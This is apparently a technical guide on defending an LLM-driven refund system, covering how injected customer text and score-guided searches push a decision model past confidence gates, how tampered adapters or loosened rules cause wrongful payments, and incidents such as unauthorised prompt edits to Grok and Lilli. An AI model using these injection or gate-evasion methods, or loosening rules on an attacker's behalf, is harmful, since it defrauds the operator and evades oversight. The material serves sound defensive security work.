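Li, Wu and colleagues found much worse results, although their attacker sent one prepared comment and never searched. Their threshold of 0.80 on the leading probability matches the shop's gate when there are three options. Of the 1,365 tasks that Jev 1.13 answered correctly with a neutral comment, 631 (46%) became wrong with a leading probability above the threshold when the comment stated a false result. The next table shows how many of the decisions that passed the threshold were wrong, out of 1,440 tasks for each type of comment.

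| Comment | Wrong among decisions passed at 0.80 | Wrong among decisions passed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 1,251 (0.7%) | 2 of 1,091 (0.2%) |
| False result | 696 of 924 (75%) | 464 of 484 (96%) |
| False evidence | 586 of 700 (84%) | 317 of 350 (91%) |

Li, Wu and colleagues stress that a stricter threshold raised the error rate among the attacked decisions that passed. But the number of errors fell by a third for false results and by nearly half for false evidence. A shop loses money on each wrongful payment, so the stricter threshold would still have reduced its losses.

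An attacker can aim for a confident error by letting the search program run until the score clears the gate. LEVER normally stops once the wrong answer wins by a small margin, so the replay figure of 48 out of 75 overstates the gate's protection. The search that continues until the score clears the gate is a fairer test, but Wang, Chi and Jiang ran it only once, with at most 100 queries per case and a small writing model. Without a gate, a stronger writing model raised LEVER's success rate from 34% to 58% of attacked cases, counting only flips whose text passed the independent check. *JevOut* also reports that, for at least one of its four targets, many successful texts led the target to give the wrong option a probability of 0.7 or more. With three options, a probability of 0.7 is a confidence of only 0.55, so the shop's gate could still catch some of these.

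Nobody has tested a gate like the shop's against a long search by a strong writer. The results so far suggest that the gate would stop many low-effort attacks and some found by searching, but that a patient attacker would eventually get past it on some claims.

### What review costs

The gate's main expense is the staff time spent reviewing honest claims. Suppose all 100,000 monthly claims deserve approval, a review takes five minutes, and an hour of staff time costs $30. The share of clean decisions that fell below the threshold in the two studies then gives a rough budget.

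| Gate | Clean decisions sent to staff | Claims a month | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.80, Li, Wu and colleagues | 13% | 13,000 | 1,100 | $33,000 |
| Probability of 0.95, Li, Wu and colleagues | 24% | 24,000 | 2,000 | $61,000 |
| Gate tested against LEVER | 26% | 26,000 | 2,200 | $65,000 |

Real refund claims may be easier or harder than these test items. The first two rows include the few clean decisions that were wrong, while the third includes only correct ones. Even so, review costs thousands of times more than the model, which would cost about $4 for all 100,000 decisions.

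If the average refund is $40, the cheapest gate in the table pays for itself once it prevents about 820 wrongful refunds a month, or 0.8% of all claims. These refunds can result from model errors as well as attacks. The shop could lower the cost by applying the strict threshold only to expensive claims, though customers might then split a large claim into several small ones.

The budget also depends on nobody deliberately filling the queue. An attacker who can't get his own claim approved automatically can still push other claims below the threshold, and at five minutes each, 1,000 of them take about 83 hours of staff time. If the reviewers cut that to one minute, they become easier to fool.

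## What counts as a rule and what changing one does

The confidence gate, the warning about outsiders' text and the separate field for the customer's message are all settings the shop can edit. A bad edit can undo any of them and affects every later claim.

### The settings that decide a refund

The written refund policy is only one of the rules at the refund endpoint.

| Setting | At the refund endpoint | An edit that would change payments |
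|---|---|---|
| Question wording | Which outcome fits the policy? | Ask which outcome the customer would consider fair |
| Option names | "Approve", "reject", "review" | Rename "review" to "unclear" |
| Definitions | "Approve" requires damage reported within 30 days | Delete the time limit |
| Option list and order | Three options, "approve" first | Add "partial refund" |
| Policy text or system prompt | The refund policy and a warning about outsiders' text | Delete the warning |
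| Thresholds | Confidence of at least 0.70 | Lower it to 0.40 |
| Routing code | Pays when "approve" passes the gate | Pay "review" claims as well |
| Model version | Jev 1.14 | Switch to another version or product |

Most developers would expect a colleague to review and test a change to the payment program. The settings in the table can affect the same payments, but many are only words or numbers in a configuration file, so an edit looks minor. A bad edit also raises no error, because the model still returns a permitted answer.

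### Lowering the gate from 0.70 to 0.40

With three options, a confidence of 0.40 corresponds to a much lower probability than the 0.80 the gate required before:

(3p − 1) / 2 = 0.40, so p = 0.60

Suppose "approve" scores between 0.60 and 0.80 on 4% of claims, or 4,000 claims a month. Staff used to check these claims, but the shop now pays them without review. At $40 each, they total $160,000 a month.

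Many of these customers deserve their refunds. But if Jev is well calibrated on these claims and their average probability is 0.70, about 1,200 of them should not be paid, and paying them costs the shop $48,000 a month. A successful injection in a single claim costs the shop $40, so an attacker would need 1,200 successful injections a month to do the same damage.

The edit could even look like an improvement, because nothing would flag the wrongful refunds and staff would spend less time on claims. At five minutes a review, they would save 333 hours a month, worth $10,000.

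A lower gate also makes injection easier. The dishonest claim that scored 0.55 for "approve" needed another 0.25 to pass the old gate but needs only 0.05 to pass the new one. Wu and Lim's template search raised the probability of the attacker's answer by 0.084 on average.

There can be good reasons to move a threshold. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) used Jev to find eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service. With a threshold of 0.50 for every kind, Jev had an F1 score of 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed clauses and false alarms. Choosing a separate threshold for each kind, using 1,000 other examples, raised the score to 0.75 with the same model and questions.

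A threshold can perform worse in use than it did in testing. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, chose thresholds on one half of a dataset so that a screening step would miss 5% of the cases it should catch. On the other half, the step missed more than 5% in roughly half of 500 random splits. On the smaller tasks, it missed at least 10% to 17%, depending on the task, in the worst one in twenty splits. The shop should therefore choose a new gate using one set of claims and test it on another.

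### Option names and definitions

Each option has a short name, which the routing code reads, and can have a definition that explains what it means. A developer would expect the definition to determine what the option covers. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation on Jev and two open-weight typed decision models, Laya and Open-Jev.

The researchers gave Jev and Laya 1,200 questions about invoices, AI agent logs, security alerts and customer-service conversations. Each question had two options, "yes" and "no", with a definition for each. In the normal version, "yes" was defined to mean that some condition held, for example that a human should inspect a log, and "no" that it did not. The researchers then swapped the two definitions, stated the new pairing in the input and changed nothing else.

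A model that follows the definitions will choose the same definition in both versions but return a different name in each. Sun and colleagues counted a flip whenever the model chose a different definition.

| Option names | Laya: decisions flipped | Jev: decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| no / yes | 76.9% | 32.5% |
| false / true | 49.7% | 31.9% |
| rejected / accepted | 45.8% | 13.8% |
| negative / positive | 48.3% | 4.2% |
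| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 1.7% |

Chance variation explains little of this for Jev, which changed at most 1.3% of its decisions between two identical runs. With random strings as names, the flip rates were about 7% on Laya and 2% on Jev, close to the rates for numbers and letters. The familiar meaning of words such as "yes" therefore seems to cause most of the flips.

For Laya, swapping the definitions of "yes" and "no" mostly reversed the ranking of cases. A case that met the condition scored above one that did not 93.8% of the time before the swap, but only 23.2% of the time afterwards. Changing the decision threshold cannot correct a reversed ranking. For Jev, the same percentage fell from 81.5% to 58.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

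According to the paper's subtitle, typed decision models follow the name and not the definition. That describes Laya fairly well when the options are named "yes" and "no", but Jev still chose the same definition in two thirds of those questions. The swap is also more extreme than any normal edit, since few developers would label a refusal "yes". It tests how strongly a name affects the choice when it conflicts with the definition, not how often models choose wrongly when options are sensibly named.

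The shop could face a milder version of the problem. If it tightens the definition of "approve" to require a photograph, the model may still approve some claims without a photograph because they sound deserving. Renaming an option can also change decisions, even when its definition stays the same. On 683 questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the option names with letters changed 52.4% of Laya's answers and cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. Renaming an option is therefore a rule change and needs the same care as rewriting its definition.

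Those figures also complicate Sun and colleagues' advice to use neutral names and put the meaning in the definitions. Neutral names reduced accuracy only slightly on two-option questions, but they halved Laya's accuracy on longer lists, and nobody ran that test on Jev. Letters and numbers are also not always neutral. On Open-Jev, swapping the definitions of A and B flipped 26.0% of decisions, more than the 19.5% for "yes" and "no". Deußer and colleagues stopped numbering their options after the name "36" clashed with a question about the element with atomic number 36.

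### The order and number of options

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order of the options in 1,700 difficult academic and legal questions. Jev 1.14 changed its choice on 409 of them, or 24%. Of those changes, 113 were from a right answer to a wrong one, 120 were from wrong to right, and 176 were from one wrong answer to another. The net gain was seven correct answers, so an accuracy test would have shown almost no change. The shop has to compare decisions claim by claim to see what an edit does.

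Some of those changes are chance variation, but Jev lost substantially more correct answers from reordering than from repeating the questions in the same order. The rate is much lower on easier questions. In Li's tests on decisions that AI agents make, such as which tool to use, reversing the options changed 1.8% of Jev's answers and 30.3% of Laya's.

The difficulty of the questions probably explains the gap between 24% and 1.8%. Jev got only about half of Song and colleagues' questions right. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested open models adapted to work like Jev and found that the order of the options mostly affects which of its few highest-ranked options the model picks. At the refund endpoint, order should therefore matter most for claims where two options are close, and the 0.70 gate sends those claims to staff. A shop that acted on the leading answer alone would be at greater risk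 from a reordered list.

Adding an option changes the odds between the existing ones. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, offered Jev 1.13 two options, the right answer and its strongest rival, then added a third. Even an option from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed the odds between the first two by a factor of about 1.2. On 1,000 customer questions to a bank, one added option changed the leading answer in 5% to 6% of cases. The rate was 15% when the new option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer.

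The paraphrase result matters if the shop decides to split "reject" into "not covered" and "suspected fraud". In the bank test and a similar one, on questions where both original options had some support, the paraphrase lowered the right answer's average probability only from 0.656 to 0.640, but lowered the original wrong answer's from 0.344 to 0.236. Splitting "reject" could similarly make "approve" the most probable option on claims where "reject" used to be. The fourth option would also lower the probability needed to pass the gate from 0.80 to 0.775.

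Adding a separate question to the same request looks much safer. Rajput and colleagues added as many as 128 unrelated yes/no questions, and the average probability of the right answer changed by less than 0.001. The shop could add a question about the type of damage without noticeably changing its refund decisions, as long as the routing code ignores the new answer.

### Wording, policy text and the model

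Li reworded the instructions of several tasks but kept the option definitions the same. Across four wordings and two samples of cases, accuracy on a task varied by 5 to 15 percentage points for both Jev and Laya, though some of that range comes from the different samples.

Wording also affects resistance to injection. If the shop relied on a warning to ignore outside information, deleting that one sentence could let most of the attacks it had stopped succeed again. Subramanian replaced a single comparison question with a list of yes/no checks on each answer. With this change, a note claiming verification succeeded less often on all but one of the vulnerable models.

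Changing the model can alter decisions even if the shop changes no other rule. An upgrade can reduce one weakness and make another worse. In Li, Wu and colleagues' tests without a warning, Jev 1.14 resisted false results much better than Jev 1.13 but was more easily misled by false evidence.

The same threshold can also pass very different shares of claims depending on the model. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports a mean confidence of about 0.66 for OpenAI's Decisions API and 0.98 for a version of Google's Gemma, although their accuracies were much closer. A threshold of 0.80 would probably pass nearly all of Gemma's decisions and far fewer of OpenAI's.

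Even "confidence" can refer to different quantities. Li found that Laya's confidence field differs from its leading probability by 0.30 on average, because Laya calculates confidence from the spread of all the probabilities. A shop that switched to Laya and kept its 0.70 threshold would apply a different rule.

The shop can at least make sure that a model change is deliberate. Rajput and colleagues specified the model version in every request and set their program to stop if a different version responded. The requested version handled all 299,463 calls.

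### DICE: correct answers that lead to wrong actions

Some developers place other LLMs around the decision model. One extracts facts from a document to build the state, another writes the question, and a third interprets the answer for the code that acts on it. In *DICE*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) call these components adapters and test what happens when an attacker controls the output of one. The attacker does not control Jev, the original document, the policy or the final decision code.

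In the first of three small studies with invented cases, the extraction adapter changed only the extracted expiry date in six records that should have led to a refusal. It moved the date by up to five days, with at most five attempts per record. Jev judged correctly on the altered facts, and the program approved all six.

In the second study, the question adapter changed the question from whether permission should be granted to whether it should be withheld, but the program still treated "yes" as approval. Each of the 12 cases failed a condition of the policy, so "yes" was the correct answer to the reversed question. Jev answered "yes" in 11 cases, and the program approved all 11. Jev answered the remaining case wrongly, and Dong and colleagues kept it in the total but did not count it as a successful attack.

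In the third study, twelve records had qualified for approval until an update, such as a suspension, changed their status. The output adapter passed on Jev's genuine answer from before the update, and the program wrongly approved all twelve.

| What the adapter changed | Check that failed: wrong approvals let through | Check that worked: wrong approvals let through | Valid cases the working check accepted |
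|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted fact | Standard question, but no comparison with the source: 6 of 6 | Compare the facts with the source document: 0 of 6 | 33 of 36 |
| Question | Ask an LLM whether the question matches the policy: 11 of 12 | Confirm that "yes" means approval: 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Answer used | Confirm that the answer really came from Jev: 12 of 12 | Match the answer to the current request: 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

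The LLM check on the question missed the reversal because the reversed version still mentioned every condition in the policy. It also rejected two of the twelve valid questions. A similar check caught the change in a separate set of 36 cases where the reversal was worded differently, so whether such checks work depends on the wording.

Comparing the facts with the source wrongly rejected three of 36 valid extractions. The 36 were related versions of only 12 records, so the error rate is very uncertain. If the same rate applied to the refund endpoint, it would needlessly send about 8,300 claims a month to staff.

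The three changes also produced wrong decisions in all 36 further cases. Dong and colleagues had written those cases so that the changes could flip the decision. The results therefore show that the failures are possible, but not how common they are. The researchers also assume that the attacker already controls an adapter and do not show how the attacker would gain that control.

A developer could reverse a question by accident. If someone rewrites a yes/no question from "Should the shop pay?" to "Should the shop refuse?", the payment code has to change too. A reviewer who checks the question and the code separately could miss a mismatch, because each looks correct on its own.

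The refund endpoint avoids some of this risk because its question is fixed text. If the shop had an LLM write a new question after reading each customer's message, an injection in the message might change the question as well as the evidence. Dong and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

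## Admin tokens and approval of rule changes

Lowering the refund endpoint's confidence gate from 0.70 to 0.40 could expose the shop to as many as 1,200 successful injections a month. The official way to make that edit requires an admin token. The shop has to control who gets a token and what else must happen before a new rule takes effect.

### One change from request to production

The shop's rules service is the program that stores the rules and accepts changes to them. Suppose someone asks it to lower the gate to 0.40. The request may come from an honest manager who wants to save staff time, or from an intruder who has stolen her password. The two requests look the same, so both have to go through the same steps.

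| Step | What happens | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the caller | The service checks who is calling | Anonymous changes |
| Check the token's scope | The service checks that the token permits this action on these rules | Callers who may only request decisions |
| Validate the change | The service rejects values outside set limits | Typing errors and extreme settings |
| Get a second approval | Another person reads and accepts the exact change | One dishonest employee or one stolen token |
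| Sign and number the rules | A signing service signs the whole rule set | Edits made directly in storage, and the return of old rules |
| Test on stored cases | Old and new rules decide the same past claims | Edits that read well but decide badly |
| Release in stages | The new rules decide a small share of claims first | Errors that would otherwise affect every claim at once |
| Log the change | A separate system records who did what | Changes that nobody can trace |
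| Keep a way back | The previous rules stay ready for use | A known mistake that keeps running |

If the shop sets a lower limit of 0.60 for the gate, validation could reject this request for 0.40 without human review. The limit works better on the probability needed for payment than on the confidence, because adding options loosens the gate even when the confidence threshold stays the same. Changing the limit should require a different token from changing the gate, or an intruder with one token could lower the limit and then the gate.

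### Separate tokens for decisions and for rules

The shop's website requests about 3,300 decisions a day, so its credential has to be stored on a server that faces the public internet. An intruder who copies that credential should only be able to request decisions. He could still do harm by running a score-guided search on the shop's real question at the shop's expense.

Many services issue limited credentials through OAuth 2.0, a standard in which an authorization server hands out tokens and the receiving service checks what each token permits. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, RFC 9700) recommends giving each token the fewest privileges its use requires. A token should name the service that may accept it (its audience) and the actions it permits (its scope), and the service should check both on every request.

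At the refund endpoint, the tokens could look like this. The lifetimes are only illustrative.

| Token | Holder | What it permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The website | Requesting decisions | 1 hour |
| Proposal | Staff who write the refund policy | Submitting a rule change | 15 minutes |
| Approval | Other staff | Accepting or rejecting someone else's change | 15 minutes |
| Release | The release program | Publishing a rule set that has passed its tests | 5 minutes |

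A scope has no effect unless the service checks it. *Broken function level authorization* describes a common failure from the 2023 list of API risks by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The service relies on the calling program to use admin functions only when it should, so an ordinary caller who knows or guesses the address of an admin function can call it. Sometimes the caller only has to change the type of request. For example, the website's token might properly allow it to read the current gate at an address where an unchecked write request would change the gate. The remedy is to refuse every action by default and allow each one only to callers who need it.

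Each request to Jev includes the question and its options, so most of the shop's rules are in its own code and configuration rather than at the vendor. The shop therefore has to protect more than the vendor's API key. Anyone with a credential for the code repository, the configuration database or the release program can also change what the endpoint does, even if that credential isn't called an admin token.

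### Making a stolen token useless

An ordinary token is a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it. A short lifetime helps against a thief who finds an old token in a log file, but not much against a program that uses the token within seconds, because loosening a rule takes only one request.

A stronger protection is to tie the token to a private key that never leaves its holder's device. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, or RFC 9449, describe one method:

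1. The authorization server issues a token tied to the holder's public key.
2. For each request, the holder's program signs a fresh proof with the private key. The proof contains the request's address and method, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
3. The service checks that the key matches the token, that the proof is recent and that its contents match the request.

A thief who has only the token can't produce the proof. If he also copies a proof, it works only for one address and one method, and only for seconds or minutes. A service can prevent reuse by remembering the identifiers of the proofs it has seen, although Fett and colleagues note that this may not be feasible when several servers share an address but don't share a record of those identifiers.

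A second method ties each token to a certificate, as specified in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), from the internet standards body IETF. The token holder's program presents a certificate when it connects, and the service must reject the token if it is tied to a different certificate. Replacing the certificate also invalidates every token tied to the old one.

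DPoP has an important gap when used for rule changes. Its proof covers the address and HTTP method of a request but not the body, which contains the new gate value. Someone who can alter the request in transit could replace 0.65 with 0.40 and leave the proof valid. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to prevent this, which is enough in many systems. But if the shop decrypts traffic at an intermediate server, an intruder there could change the value. The approver should therefore see the values that the service received.

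Neither method protects against malicious software on the manager's computer. Even if the key can't be copied out of a hardware module, the software can use it to sign new proofs while the computer is online. Fett and colleagues also describe a bank employee who prepares proofs for future dates at work and uses them later on another machine. The service can prevent this by issuing unpredictable values and requiring each proof to include a recent one.

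The two OAuth documents differ on how practical it is to limit a token to one service. Fett and colleagues say this has proved "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments", while Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend it and note that the client needs no cryptography for it. The difficulty arises mainly for programs that call many services. The shop has one rules service, so it has little reason not to limit its tokens this way. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, June 2025) proposes additions to the general guidance for threats that researchers discovered after the guidance was published.

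### A second person's approval

All these checks pass when the manager herself makes a bad change, so a second person needs to approve it. The service should refuse an approval from the account that proposed the change, and no token should permit both proposing and approving. The approval should apply to the hash of the exact change, so any later edit cancels the approval.

The approver also needs to see what the change does. The number of extra claims the shop would pay without review, and their value, are more useful than "0.70 to 0.40", which looks like a small adjustment.

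Two people can still collude, and one person may control two accounts. Approvers also make mistakes. If each approver misses one bad change in five, a dishonest colleague who can submit the same change to three approvers in turn has a 49% chance of getting it approved (1 − 0.8³). The service should therefore show each approver any earlier refusals of the change.

### Signed rules, version numbers and expiry

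After approval, a signing service signs the complete rule set and gives it the next version number. The refund endpoint loads rules only if the signature is valid, so it rejects any rules an intruder has edited directly in storage. The signing key has to be on a separate system from the rules service, because an attacker with full control of that service can bypass any check that runs there.

A single signature should cover all the settings together, including the question, the routing code and the model version. If each part had its own signature, an intruder could combine a genuine old question with genuine new code. For example, if the shop had reversed a yes/no question and updated the code to match, using the old question with the new code would reverse the meaning of the model's answers, and the shop would pay the claims that the model had rejected.

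Old rule sets are also a risk because their signatures remain valid. If version 38 used a gate of 0.40 during a trial, an intruder who can write to the storage but can't sign could put version 38 back. The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates securely, prevents such replays with version numbers. The program that receives updates stores the highest version it has accepted and rejects anything lower. The refund endpoint would have to keep that number somewhere the intruder can't write, and not lose it when the shop restores a backup.

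An intruder can also block new rules. If version 42 lowered the gate by mistake and the correction in version 43 never arrives, the endpoint keeps using version 42 because it is still the newest it has seen. The Update Framework therefore also puts expiry dates on signed files. It gives the shortest expiry to a small file that points to the current version, so the operator can renew that file often without re-signing the others.

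A shorter expiry period reduces the loss from a blocked rule correction, but a fault in the signing service then stops automatic payments sooner. The 0.40 gate costs about $1,600 a day in wrongful refunds, so with a seven-day expiry, blocking its correction would cost at most about $11,000. Once the rules expire, the safe response is to send every claim to staff, which takes about 280 hours of work and costs $8,300 a day. If the shop renews a seven-day file every day, it has about six days to repair a fault before the rules expire.

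### Stored cases and staged release

The test runs the old and new rules on the same past claims, for which staff have already established the right outcome. To test a new threshold, the shop can reuse its stored probabilities. To test new wording, new options or a new model version, it has to query the model again, which costs about four cents on Jev for 1,000 claims of 1,000 tokens each.

The test should compare the actions the shop's program takes, not only the leading answers. Lowering the gate doesn't change any leading answer, so an accuracy test would show no difference. Comparing the actions on 1,000 typical claims would show about 40 that move from staff to automatic payment, including about 12 that the shop should not pay. If the test involves new queries, some differences will be due to chance, and running the old rules twice shows how many to expect.

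The stored claims should also include known attacks, because an edit that deletes the warning about outsiders' text might not change the decisions on honest claims.

Tests and approvers catch different mistakes. A reviewer could easily think that reversing the order of the options is harmless, while a test would show which decisions change. A careful reader would immediately question a new sentence in the policy that exempts one supplier's products from the time limit. But if the exemption affects one claim in 5,000, a test of 1,000 claims has only an 18% chance of including an affected claim. In production, the exemption would affect about 20 claims a month.

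The shop signs a rule set before testing it, so a rule set that fails the tests still has a valid signature. The endpoint should therefore require a second signature, which the release program adds only after the rule set passes.

The shop then applies the new rules to a share of live claims, perhaps 1% on the first day and 10% on the second. The first day covers about 33 claims, which is enough to reveal a program that crashes but not a gate that is too low. If the share of claims going to staff falls from 13% to 9%, the expected difference is about one claim among 33. Among 333 it is about 13, roughly twice the normal chance variation. On the second day, the 0.40 gate would cost the shop about $160 instead of $1,600. The shop should assign customers, rather than individual claims, to the old or new rules. Otherwise, a customer could keep filing until a claim falls under the weaker gate.

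### Logs and the way back

For each change, the log should record who proposed it, who approved it, the version number, and the hash of the rules before and after. No admin token should allow anyone to edit or delete these entries. The shop should also store the version number with each refund decision. If the 0.40 gate runs on all claims for three days before someone notices, the shop can use the version number to find the roughly 400 claims it paid without review, about 120 of which it should have refused. Restoring the old gate stops further losses but doesn't recover the money already paid out.

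Replay protection complicates rolling back, because the endpoint refuses old version numbers. To undo version 42, the shop has to sign the contents of version 41 again as version 43. Those contents have already passed approval and testing, so one person could reasonably have permission to do this alone. The permission should cover only the version immediately before the current one, because an intruder who could restore any version could choose the weakest rules the shop had ever used.

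### Why a model must not hold an admin token

Suppose the shop lets an AI agent both read customers' complaints and adjust the refund rules. A customer can then write a complaint that persuades the agent to loosen the rules. The rules service receives a request with a valid token, the right scope and the right key, because the request comes from the agent. The customer has no authority to change the rules but has used the agent's authority to do so. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

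A low attack success rate offers little protection here, because an attacker needs to succeed only once to change the rule for every claim. At the 1.8% rate that Wu and Lim measured for Jev, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and another agent may be much more or less resistant, but the shop would be taking the risk with every message the agent reads.

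A typed decision model writes no text and holds no token, but the shop's program acts on its answers. If "relax the gate" were a possible answer and the program carried it out, an attacker would only need to inject text that made the model choose it. Rule changes should therefore never be among the options when the model is asked about content from outsiders.

Coding assistants have had this kind of problem in practice. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS, Amazon's cloud division, responds to research on two of its assistants. If a user with an open chat had the assistant read a malicious file, text in the file could lead it to run commands, some without human confirmation.

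AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a related flaw that didn't require deceiving a model. When a developer opened a malicious project and confirmed that he trusted it, commands in its configuration files could run automatically. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that such a file could steal the developer's AWS credentials. Amazon's fix requires approval before the start of any MCP server, a program that gives an assistant access to tools or data. Developers often keep credentials in environment variables, so the fix also restricts which of these variables the servers can read. This restriction is more dependable than the approval requirement because it still works when someone approves a server they shouldn't.

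The same applies to the shop's agent. Asking a person to confirm each rule change gives some protection, but keeping the token where the agent can't reach it is safer. The agent can still draft a proposal, which has no effect until an employee submits it under her own token. The approver should know that an agent wrote the draft, since a customer's text may have influenced both the change and the reasons given for it.

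### Three incidents

#### Grok's prompt, May 2025

xAI confirmed that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. VentureBeat quotes the company's statement, according to which the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the existing review of prompt changes. Grok's responses that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

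xAI had a review process, but someone got around it to make this change. Requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the change only if nobody could publish a prompt without it. If Grok had loaded only signed prompts, and the signing service had required an approval, skipping the review would have left the old prompt in place.

The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. Any safeguards it added after that did not prevent the one in May.

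xAI promised further checks on employees' changes and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Publication helps outsiders notice a bad change, but only after the company has made it, and only if the published prompt is the one Grok actually uses. It would suit the refund endpoint less well, because attackers could then practise on the shop's exact question.

#### The Amazon Q Developer extension, July 2025

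AWS confirmed in July 2025 that an attacker had put malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant for Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in the next version.

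AWS (2025) explains in a second bulletin how an outsider could get such a token. Anyone could propose a change to the repository, and the build service, CodeBuild, could run the proposed code automatically. That code could then copy the token from the build system's memory. AWS now advises customers not to run untrusted contributors' code automatically and to remove write permission from these tokens unless absolutely necessary.

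The scope check would have stopped the attack, since a read-only token can't add code. Requiring approval before release would have given a person the chance to notice the added code. A short token lifetime would have helped much less, because the attacker's code ran during the build, when the token had to be valid. Tying the token to a key might not have helped, because the code could use anything available to the build system.

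AWS says that a syntax error prevented the code from executing, but Wiz's *CodeBreach*, a report by a cloud security company, says that the code did execute on users' machines and failed because of a typo. In both accounts, the attacker's mistake prevented the damage, not one of AWS's controls. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0, but the malicious code remains on any computer that still has the old version. By contrast, the refund endpoint's rules run on the shop's own servers, so the shop can replace them everywhere at once.

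In January 2026, Wiz disclosed a related weakness in other AWS repositories. AWS confirmed that the filters meant to restrict builds to trusted accounts were too loose. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker could have obtained a token with full admin rights over a repository, which let its holder add code to the main branch and approve proposed changes. Two-person approval does not protect against such a token. AWS (2026) replaced credentials and examined its build and account logs, without which it would have had no good way of knowing whether anyone had exploited the weakness. It concluded that nobody besides the researchers had done so.

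#### McKinsey's Lilli, March 2026

McKinsey (2026) confirmed on 11 March that a security researcher had reported a vulnerability in Lilli, the consulting firm's internal AI tool. It said it had fixed the issue within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. McKinsey did not mention Lilli's prompts in the statement.

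CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, reports in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that an autonomous agent found 22 API addresses that required no login. One of them stored users' searches and inserted field names from the request directly into a database command, so the agent could add commands of its own. CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. It also says that the database held the prompts for Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform, and that a single command could have changed them. CodeWall describes its tests as limited to verification and doesn't claim to have altered a prompt.

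D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall has not published the exact requests, so outsiders can't confirm every step or number. Some retellings also go beyond CodeWall's report. CodeWall lists 95 "configs" that include prompts and model settings, but a security director quoted by The Stack refers to 95 writable system prompts. By contrast, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* separates what CodeWall reported from what McKinsey confirmed.

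If CodeWall's account is right, authenticating every caller would have stopped the agent at the first step. But a single missing login check should not be enough to expose the prompts. The search function needed permission to store searches, not to change prompts, so a narrower database credential would have prevented the agent from changing them. If the prompts had also been signed, Lilli could have rejected an altered one. Strict scopes on an official admin interface would have made no difference, since the agent never had to use one.

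CodeWall also says that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", but that depends on the operator. The operator can set the database to record every change and run a program that regularly compares the hash of the current prompt with that of the approved version.

### Speed and emergency changes

If an approver answers within four hours and each of the two release stages lasts a day, a rule change takes a little over two days to reach every claim. That delay is acceptable for a new refund policy but may be too long during an attack. If customers start sharing an injected sentence that produces 100 wrongful refunds a day, the shop loses $4,000 a day while it waits.

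The shop can prepare for this by approving and signing in advance a few emergency rule sets that can only reduce automatic payments. One could raise the probability needed for payment from 0.80 to 0.95, which would add about $900 a day in review costs on the earlier estimates. Another could send every claim to staff at $8,300 a day. One employee could then activate either without waiting. A thief with her token could waste the staff's time but could not use the emergency rules to get a claim paid automatically. After each release, the shop has to give these rule sets a version number just above the current one and sign them again, or the endpoint will refuse them as old.

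Changes to wording don't belong among these emergency measures, even if they seem cautious. An engineer under pressure might tell the model to weigh outside claims carefully, but that kind of warning backfired in Li, Wu and colleagues' tests.

For urgent changes that no prepared rule set covers, the shop can keep a break-glass token, a sealed credential that lets one person publish a change without prior approval. Using the token should alert several colleagues immediately, and the change should expire after a few hours unless a second person accepts it. The validation limits and the tests on stored cases should still apply, since they take only minutes.

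An intruder with the break-glass token could still do serious damage in those hours, especially if accomplices file thousands of claims. The payment system therefore needs its own hourly limit on automatic refunds that no token for the decision rules can change. If 87% of claims pass automatically, the shop normally pays about $4,800 an hour. A limit of $10,000 would leave room for busy periods and cap automatic payments in a four-hour attack at $40,000.

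## How bad records get into retraining data

Signing the rules doesn't protect what a model learns when the shop retrains it. The shop can't retrain Jev, so suppose it has switched to an open typed decision model and retrains that on a million past claims, about ten months' worth.

### The retraining loop

| Step | What happens at the refund endpoint | Who can write there, apart from insiders |
|---|---|---|
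| Log | The program stores each claim with the model's answer | Customers, through messages and photographs; suppliers, through product descriptions |
| Label | A staff decision, an appeal or a later outcome becomes the "correct" answer | Outside labellers; customers who appeal or rate a decision |
| Add | The shop buys labelled claims from a data supplier | The supplier |
| Filter | A program removes duplicates and unclear cases | Nobody |
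| Train | A program divides the records into training and test sets and updates the model | Nobody |

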